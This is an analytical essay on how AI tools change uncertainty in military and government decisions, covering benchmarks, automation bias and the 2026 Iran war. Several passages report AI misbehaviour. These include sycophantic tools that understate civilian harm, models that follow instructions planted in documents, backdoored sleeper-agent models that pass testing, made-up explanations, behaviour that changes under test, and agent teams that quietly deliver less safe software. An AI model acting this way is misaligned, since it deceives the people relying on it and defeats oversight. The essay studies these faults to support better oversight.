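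Another wave of optimism came in the 1990s with the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that satellites, precision weapons and computer networks would transform war. Admiral William Owens, a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, titled his 2000 book *Lifting the Fog of War*. The technology gave American forces a great advantage in finding and hitting conventional targets. In Iraq, however, it reduced uncertainty about the positions of tanks much more than uncertainty about the country's politics. American forces reached Baghdad within three weeks of invading in 2003, but they found none of the stockpiles of banned weapons that their government had expected, and then spent years fighting an insurgency for which they had not prepared.

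These failures had specific causes, some of which the new tools avoid. The body count depended on reports from people whose careers benefited from high numbers, whereas an image of a vehicle is not distorted by that incentive. Language models can read a local newspaper or summarise thousands of intercepted conversations, which the sensors of the 1990s could not, so they offer some evidence about politics as well as the positions of forces. But armed forces still choose what to count, and a headquarters that judges its software by the number of targets it produces would repeat McNamara's mistake, even with better data.

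The strongest reply is that forecasters now publish their predictions in advance and have them scored. *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, PRIO's article on an earlier VIEWS competition, claims only that the fog can be "partially lifted". As evidence, it reports a test in which the combined forecast of all the models was significantly better than the average individual forecast. McNamara's staff had no comparable test of whether their numbers could predict the course of the war, and no armed force has published one for the planning tools it uses today.

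## What new uncertainty do the tools bring with them?

Armed forces have not published scores for their planning software, so officers have to judge for themselves how much to trust it. This is difficult because a faulty answer usually looks the same as a sound one. Faults also have different causes, from outdated records to enemy deception, and a check that catches one kind can miss others.

### Old, missing and unfamiliar data

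Suppose a system holds a correct list of 100 enemy vehicles, and each day one in ten of those still in place moves away. After a week, only about 48 are in their listed positions. The system's map still shows 100 identical icons, unless its designers made it show the age of each record. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can directly inform decisions to use force, and an outdated record led to the strike at Minab in the 2026 war with Iran.

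The tools make missing data harder to notice. Satellites find tanks more easily in open desert than under trees, so a map built from their images will show few tanks in a forest even if many are there. "No vehicles detected" can mean that a sensor covered the area and found nothing, or that no sensor covered it. In its review of support systems for commanders, CSET names sensor availability as one source of such bias.

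Learned models also tend to fail in situations unlike their training data. An image classifier typically divides a total score of 100% among the categories its developers gave it. If the only categories are tank, truck and bus, it has to label a combine harvester as one of them, sometimes with a high score. The user sees a box labelled "tank" and can't tell that the training images included no harvesters. CSET points out that combat data are scarce, so a wartime tool will often be used on things missing from its training data.

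A tool can also become misleading when the world changes but its inputs look the same as before. If a crisis raises the base rate in the earlier warning example from 2% of weeks to 10%, the probability that an alarm is correct rises from 27% to 67%. A tool tuned on the quiet years would still display 27%, so its figure would be least accurate during the crisis, when the government most needed it.

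### Guesses presented as facts

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible name or date whether or not it has learned the fact, and the user sees equally fluent text in both cases.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this tendency with a test called AA-Omniscience. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and engineering. A model can answer, answer in part, or decline. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted it didn't know.

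Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

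A rate of 59% is a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. Those 12 are more than half of the 21 questions in every 100 that it fails to answer correctly, so it too guesses often. But a user who asks 100 questions receives at most about 91 definite answers, of which about 12, or 13%, are false.

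By comparison, an imaginary cautious model that can correctly answer only 60 of the 100 questions and has a hallucination rate of 4% would give fewer than two wrong answers and decline nearly all the other questions, so less than 3% of its definite answers would be false. An analyst looking for leads to check might prefer the model that can answer more questions correctly, while an officer confirming what a building is used for might prefer the cautious one. A confident guess would make the officer more certain without providing any evidence, whereas the officer rightly remains as uncertain as before when a model declines to answer.

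Models guess partly because many tests reward guessing, as *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explained when it introduced Artificial Analysis' own test. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing a fact correctly, and a right answer earns a point while a wrong one loses nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so declining is better. Developers who choose between versions of a model by the usual scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses.

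Hallucination has declined quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate on the older version of the test fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Such rapid change also creates some uncertainty, because staff who have learned how far to trust one version have to learn again when the supplier replaces it.

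Buyers also can't rely on a single published figure. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Figures of 2% and 51% for the same model can both be correct if the tests use different questions and count errors differently. Neither figure is the rate for a foreign ministry's own tool. AA-Omniscience tests the knowledge stored in a model, while a government system usually also searches documents, which should reduce guessing when the documents contain the answer.

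### Different answers to the same question

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, according to probabilities it computes, so it can give different answers to the same question. A small change in wording can also change the answer. Two headquarters might ask the same system how many launchers are in an image and get "four" and "five". Each would see only its own answer, with no sign that the other's was different.

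*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how consistently 18 AI models answer 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on four tries at all four variants to pass a group, those five passed an average of 86% of the groups.

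These results probably overstate how often the models fail at ordinary easy tasks, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. But nearly all the models in the final comparison came out after they had finished writing the questions, so the selection did not directly target those models.

The gap between the two standards is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. In that case, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86% because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

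Asking a model the same question again therefore exposes only some errors. An analyst who gets three different counts for one image can tell that the model is unreliable, but may trust it if it gives the same wrong count three times. Asking another company's model can also miss errors. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. An analyst who consulted several of those models would have found them in agreement and wrong. The models came from different companies, so there would have been no shared feed to which the analyst could trace this false confirmation.

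The errors were also concentrated in reading images, a skill that military tools need. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, most often from misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Giving a model more time to reason helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its score under the strict standard from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

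### Why the average is a poor guide

Suppose a military uses a tool's estimates to supply two artillery batteries, and sends one 500 shells too many and the other 500 too few. The average error is zero, but the second battery runs out of ammunition. Accurate weather summaries don't make up for a missed attack either, so an institution that acts on thousands of outputs needs to know how bad the tool's errors can be and how often serious ones occur.

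Models with similar average scores can differ greatly in how consistently they answer correctly. In Kelly and colleagues' results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try but by 29.4 points when every answer in a group had to be right. A buyer who looked only at single-try scores would see the two models as nearly equal. Some of Opus's failures were refusals to answer, which the user can at least see.

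The quality of the worst tenth of a language model's results is a more practical measure than the worst conceivable output, which no institution can plan for because a model can in principle write anything. The consequences of an error also matter. A mistaken word in a translated press summary does little harm, so a ministry may need to know only the average quality of that work. The average is not enough when a tool could mislabel a target, or when an enemy could learn to provoke its mistakes.

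### Probabilities, agreement and explanations

A tool's stated probabilities are a reliable guide to its uncertainty only if they are calibrated. Suppose a tool attaches 90% to each of 100 judgements and 70 turn out to be true. Its Brier score is 0.25, no better than if it had answered "50%" every time. Stating 70% would have improved the score to 0.21. The tool's judgements contain useful information, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit for anyone who takes the numbers literally.

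If a tool is overconfident, an institution can discover this by scoring a few hundred of the tool's judgements, and can learn to read "90%" as "70%". This works for frequent questions, such as whether a convoy will arrive on time, but surprise attacks are too rare to provide enough cases. The correction may also stop being accurate after the supplier updates the model.

Models also differ in how often they express doubt in words. Anthropic's models hedged or offered an alternative in 39% of their wrong answers to Kelly and colleagues' questions, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. These figures are approximate because another AI model labelled the answers. The researchers did not label the correct answers, so it is unknown whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. An officer who switches from one company's tool to another's could easily mistake a difference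 in style for a difference in the evidence.

AI tools can also mislead through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. This arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down its estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission, though they do not say how often this happens. The commander would see the low estimate as good news from a neutral source.

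A tool's agreement is weaker evidence if the tool tends to agree with its user. Suppose an analyst thinks a convoy is 60% likely to be military, and consults a tool that is right about such questions 80% of the time when it answers independently of the user's view. If it always answers independently, a "yes" should raise the analyst's estimate to 86%. If it simply agrees with the analyst in a random half of cases and answers independently in the rest, a "yes" should raise the estimate to only 69%. If it always agrees, the estimate should stay at 60%, however well the answer is written.

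A "no" should lower the estimate to 27% whether the tool is honest or agrees automatically half of the time, because automatic agreement never produces a "no". An analyst should therefore give disagreement from the sycophantic tool as much weight as disagreement from the honest one, but will see it half as often.

Training can reward the wrong behaviour in other ways. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that learns to favour targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter more. Its target list could be accurate in every entry and still be a poor guide to what to do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list a bias towards escalatory advice among the possible faults, and suggest that a system trained to follow existing doctrine could do badly against an enemy with irregular tactics.

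An officer who doubts an answer can ask the tool to explain it, but the explanation may not describe how the tool reached it. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, which is often helpful, but CSET warns that they can also produce made-up justifications. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of them, the model's response contained the correct result, worked out step by step, but then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 cases came from small, fast models.

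Sometimes there is no written reasoning to inspect. At its lowest effort setting, Gemini 4 Argon produced no reasoning text and still answered 89% of the questions correctly. Models also often treat a task as a possible test, which makes tests a less reliable guide to how they will behave in use.

### Decoys, false reports and tampered training data

An enemy can exploit any of these weaknesses to cause errors. A factory manager knows roughly how often the machines fail, but a tool's error rate in war depends partly on how hard the enemy tries to cause errors. The enemy also chooses when to try, and will probably wait until an error would do the most damage.

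An opponent can deceive a system through its sensors. A dummy vehicle can make the system report a tank that isn't there, while a net or a roof can hide a real one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 16% of model failures involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped with another, though nobody had camouflaged those objects to defeat the model. An opponent who can buy access to the same commercial model, or a similar one, could test disguises on it until one worked.

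An enemy can mislead a system by planting false social media posts, sending misleading radio messages or feeding a false story to several news sites. Software that counts each copy as a separate report will treat the rumour as well supported. Language models have a further weakness because they receive both instructions and evidence as text. A model asked only to summarise a document may follow an instruction contained in it.

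Deception can make both an alarm and its absence less informative. If the rival in the warning example stages enough feints to set off the alarm in 30% of the weeks when no attack is coming, instead of 5%, the chance of attack after an alarm falls from 27% to 6%. If the rival instead learns to hide half of the preparations that the tool would have detected, the chance of attack after a week without an alarm rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. A government that doesn't know about the deception will keep using the old figures, so it will overestimate the risk in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

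Tampering with training data happens earlier and is harder to detect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the examples so that the model learns something subtly wrong, from "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A sleeper agent might pass every test and then direct attacks at allied forces in a real operation. Experiments indicate that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it.

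An adversary needs access to the training data or the model to plant such behaviour, and getting that access is harder than building a dummy tank. Rosen and Anderson-Samways base their warning on experiments and cite no case from a war. Even so, a tool's long record of correct answers is evidence against ordinary faults but only weak evidence against a fault that someone designed to stay hidden.

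### Teams of AI agents

Some newer systems divide a task among several AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out many steps with little supervision. One agent might analyze imagery, another estimate how many civilians are nearby, and a third match weapons to targets. The agents may behave badly as a group even if each one behaves well on its own.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with versions of Anthropic's Claude. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the detection target meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000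 each, which would cost $108,000 and exceed the total budget of $100,000. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models' scores fell by 12 to 17.

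These results show that agent teams are hard to predict. A good score for one agent does not show how a team of the same agents will perform, and a team that does well on one task may do poorly on the next. The user of the sepsis software would receive a finished program with no sign that the team had settled for detecting fewer patients.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, a term from the study of human groups. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than an agent working alone, and so discovered fewer of its dangers. When they did discover one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher when the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, discovering harm and attempting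 a fix. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and a requirement that agents review each other's work. The best results came from giving one agent responsibility for the whole system's safety and authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This combination brought the sepsis teams back into the range of the single agents.

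The experiment tested one company's models on civilian tasks designed to have conflicting goals. Military goals conflict too. A headquarters may want to destroy a target quickly and keep civilians safe, and a team of agents could complete every part of that task without any of them checking the combined recommendation.

### How human staffs compare

A tool's faults increase a government's uncertainty only if they are worse, or harder to recognise, than those of the people whose work it replaces. Human staffs also guess, contradict themselves and flatter their superiors. They can also be deceived. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to convince German commanders that the main landing in France would come near Calais, not in Normandy. Responsibility also diffuses among people. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed in 1968 that people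 are slower to help in an emergency when they believe others are present.

On easy questions, the best models make fewer errors than people. Kelly and colleagues gave the original question in each group to four people, who worked without calculators or web searches. On the questions in the final test, individuals were right 91% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for the five best models across all the variants. The researchers had chosen questions that some model had failed, which lowered the models' scores, and removed those that fewer than three of the four people solved, which raised the human score.

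The comparison does not extend to consistency, because each person answered each question once and never saw the variants. If human errors were independent, someone who is right 91% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since people repeat some of their mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested this directly by retesting participants on everyday reasoning questions they had answered wrongly. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, though this varied with the type of question. That suggests a mixture of stable misunderstandings and passing slips, much as in the models. The result can't be converted into a score on *Humanity's First Exam*, which used different questions and a different measure.

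People and models do badly on different tasks. Kelly and colleagues' participants did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. The two groups answered partly different questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. This difference should help a person and a tool catch each other's errors, but it also means that officers can't judge when to trust a tool by how easy a task seems to them. An officer who has just watched a model solve a hard logical problem, for example, may not think to check the vehicle count in its summary.

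These studies also lack other comparisons. AA-Omniscience ranks models against one another but does not report how often human experts guess when they should admit ignorance. Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents but did not give the sepsis task to a human team. Kelly and colleagues tested people and models, but with no opponent trying to fool them. A fair test of deception would show the same decoys and false reports to an experienced intelligence staff and to the software, then record how often each was fooled and how confident each was at the time.

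## Do officials judge better with the tools, or only feel surer?

An official and a tool can catch each other's mistakes only if the official knows when to defer to the tool. Officials with automation bias defer too readily, while those with algorithm aversion reject the tool's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

Both errors can make people surer than they should be. Suppose an officer identifies aircraft correctly 70% of the time, a tool does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, their answer is right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the tool is right 63% of the time and the officer 37%. An officer who then treats the tool's answer as settled is too sure, and so is one who remains 70% sure of the original answer. The disagreement should leave the officer less certain than before, with entropy rising from 0.88 bits to 0.95.

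### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite the case in *What is Human in Judgment?* as an example of harmful algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

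The US Navy's investigation, however, gives little sign that anyone weighed the system's data and dismissed it. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them, and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were expecting an attack, and the airport that the airliner had left also served military aircraft. Operators had to compare successive altitude figures to tell a climb from a descent, and the flight lasted only about seven minutes. The captain relied on what his crew told him, so the accurate data in the computer did not help him.

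*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how the opposite error, trusting the machine too much, contributed to two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system in 2003. Faults in the system's automated tracking and identification led its crews to fire on friendly aircraft, killing three people. Crews normally left the system on its automatic settings. Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely.

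### Who changes their mind, and when

Horowitz and Kahn tested both errors with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features hard to see. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions said the adviser had either had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random, regardless of the description.

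People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The fall at the upper end depends on few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about a third of the maximum. Changing an answer can also improve it. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly during practice. When AI advice led them to change an answer, about 50% of the changes were improvements among those with little background in AI, and nearly 70% among those with the most.

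Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
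|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which participants followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it is wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds that the researchers counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

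The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference. Military training might explain it, but so might the way the academy selects its students. Timing might also matter, because the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots were in common use.

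The cadets paid attention to what they were told about the adviser's testing, while the public almost ignored it. The cadets' habit is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so they were responding only to the description. Officers with the same habit would need to know who did the testing, especially if the supplier wrote the description.

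The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, and they acknowledge that some of these participants may have been confident in their first answer. The count probably also includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and random assignment gave AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 rounds for 236 cadets. The published total is close to that, at 516. A cadet who was right from the start would then count as averse for not switching.

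If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, as random assignment implies, the cadets changed about 29 answers from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. The public changed about 78 from wrong to right and 143 from right to wrong. The advice therefore made the public less accurate and had little net effect on the cadets. The participants did not know that the advice, which was right half the time on a two-way question, was no better than a coin toss.

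Neither study shows how advice affects confidence when people keep their answer. If a participant misidentified an aircraft and the AI gave the same answer, the participant had no reason to switch, and the results would show no change even if the participant had become much surer of the mistake. The same could happen when a sycophantic tool agrees with an official's mistaken judgment.

### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

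Two experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) come closer to real targeting. They used a detailed replica of a military support system and involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

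Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have often assumed automation bias without testing for it, and these results support him. But the approval rate doesn't measure whether participants approved the right strikes. Being more cautious about software than about officers is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as the officers it replaces. Extra detail might have helped participants judge each case, as the abstract suggests, or only made the software's recommendations more persuasive.

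*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. The trainees watched short films and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some films carried labels like those of an image-recognition system, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected the decisions.

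Trainees also made mistakes when they relied on their own eyes. In some films, the person held an oddly shaped camera. The researchers estimate from their model that when the person wore military clothing, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the object was a rifle but only a 32% chance if it was the camera, so most would have shot someone holding a camera. The researchers then blurred the films to see whether people would rely more on the labels. They again found no significant effect, but only 27 people took part in that round, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

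### What senior officers say they would trust

Strategic decisions involve more senior people, and the evidence here is about their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read nine fictional scenarios in which the Army adopts an AI-enabled technology in a large war, and rated their trust in the technology. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, its purpose, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths.

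On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 in scenarios with the most civilian deaths. An adversary's adoption of the same technology made no significant difference to trust. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Acting on that view would be algorithm aversion.

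The officers trusted more precise systems more, but the scenarios told them how precise the system was and how many people died. In a crisis, a commander would be unsure of the precision and would have to decide before the deaths occurred. International regulation raised the officers' trust by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.11 gained by moving from the lowest to the highest precision, although regulation does not make a particular assessment more likely to be right.

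Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the fatigue and anxiety of a crisis. The scenarios describe a battlefield technology, though he argues that officers apply similar standards to AI that advises on strategy. That may be true, but an officer can much more easily check whether a munition hit its target than whether advice about deterrence was sound.

### Are people and AI better together?

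Experiments outside the military have compared people, AI systems and the two working together on the same tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, and used AI agents for most of the searching and data extraction.

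| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| 2024: person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| 2024: person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that required a choice among set options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| – where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |
| – where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
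| 2026: person with AI against person alone | +0.53 |
| 2026: person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 |

AI advice usually helps people, but a person with AI usually does worse than the better of the two alone. The main exception in the 2024 findings was tasks that people did better than the AI. People working with AI also did better at creating text or images than at choosing among options, though the gain could have arisen by chance.

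Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In one experiment they cite, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and people with the AI's advice reached 69%. For bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with its advice 90%. If the errors of people and AI were unrelated and people always settled on one of the two answers, then when only one answer was right, they picked it about 60% of the time for the reviews and 86% for the birds. Always siding with the AI on the reviews would have been right in 69% of those cases.

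This is awkward for governments, because the tools are improving faster than officials are. The best AI forecasters now match superforecasters, so most officials who use one will be less accurate than the tool, and their changes to its forecasts will probably make those forecasts less accurate on average. If the law requires a person to decide, however, the tools still help, because that person judges better with them than alone. These experiments also measure only average performance, and a commander who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop one disastrous strike.

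Newer studies also give some reason for optimism about combining people and AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they did more than copy its answers. Compared with working alone, their accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Both models date from 2024, and it is unclear how much people would add to the strongest models of 2026.

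*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. For example, an intelligence service might use software to find vehicles in satellite images and have analysts work out why they are there. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect from showing either explanations or the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these are associations, since the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

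### What people check on the screen

Even skilled officials can catch only the mistakes they have time to look for. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The harder rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unknown. It is reasonable for people to rely more on advice when they can see less, but doing so also makes them more likely to accept wrong advice.

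Tools can create time pressure as well as relieve it. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. One reviewer working an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each of the 50. Demand for targets also grows during a war. In *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026), a former senior military official says that after about two weeks commanders have worked through their prepared list and start asking how fast staff can generate more.

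The best-known claim about hurried checking concerns Israel's Lavender system. Operators reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quotes on Schneier on Security. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators may have followed their orders correctly, and any excessive trust in the system came from the rule their commanders set.

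Ranked lists affect which possibilities people consider. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left and whose screen shows a single building highlighted by the AI. The commander can ask whether that building is a valid target, but is unlikely to ask about the buildings that aren't highlighted. Psychologists call it an error of omission when people fail to act because the automation raised no alert, and an error of commission when they follow its wrong advice. Checking the top five entries on a list can prevent errors of commission, but it can't reveal a target that the software left out. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure errors of omission, so the low rate of automation bias they found among cadets covers only errors of commission.

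An officer can mistake a confidence score for one question as confidence in the whole strike. Suppose a screen displays "90%" beside a rocket launcher, meaning there is a 90% chance that the image model has identified the object correctly. There is also an 80% chance that the launcher is still there and an 85% chance that no civilians have moved nearby. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 61%. An officer who applies the 90% to the strike as a whole will feel far surer than the evidence allows, and has no prompt to check the location or the civilians. One of Lushenko's officers wanted accuracy above 95% from strike systems with no accountable human. Such a threshold gives protection only if the accuracy figure covers everything that could go wrong with the strike.

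### Do these results apply to trained staffs?

Many participants were students or members of the public who looked at pictures for a few minutes, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Military staffs know their equipment, work in teams and answer to superiors. Horowitz and Kahn reply that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do this task differently from the public. Kahn's later study with cadets weakens that reply, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of their age. *AutoAnalysis* likewise found that paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants. Rates from public surveys therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for armed forces.

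A stronger reply is that trained people make both errors too. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries were professionals, and in the Israeli experiments, military personnel who used a realistic copy of a targeting tool also showed aversion. Training may make wrong advice less persuasive, but there is no good evidence that it makes people more willing to accept correct advice.

These military experiments were also short, which is a more serious gap. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey and had no history with the adviser. Staff in a long campaign may see a tool give hundreds of correct answers before it gives a dangerous one. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

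A better tool can improve decisions and still leave people too confident. Suppose a tool is wrong in ten of every 100 cases, and wary staff catch five of the errors. Its replacement is wrong in only two cases, but the staff have stopped checking and catch neither. They now make two mistakes instead of five, but have no doubts about those two.

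## What did the 2026 Iran war show?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the campaign, the US military used the Maven Smart System far more heavily than it could in any exercise. Commanders made thousands of real decisions with the software over many weeks, which provides evidence that short experiments can't. However, most of that evidence comes from officials who have reason to praise the system or from anonymous sources.

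US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. By the ceasefire, after 38 days, the total had passed 13,000. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) counts 4,000 of these as "dynamic" targets, meaning they appeared once aircraft were already in the air. Planners presumably chose most of the other 9,000 beforehand. The United States had spent decades preparing targets for a possible war with Iran, so the first-day total is a poor measure of the software's speed.

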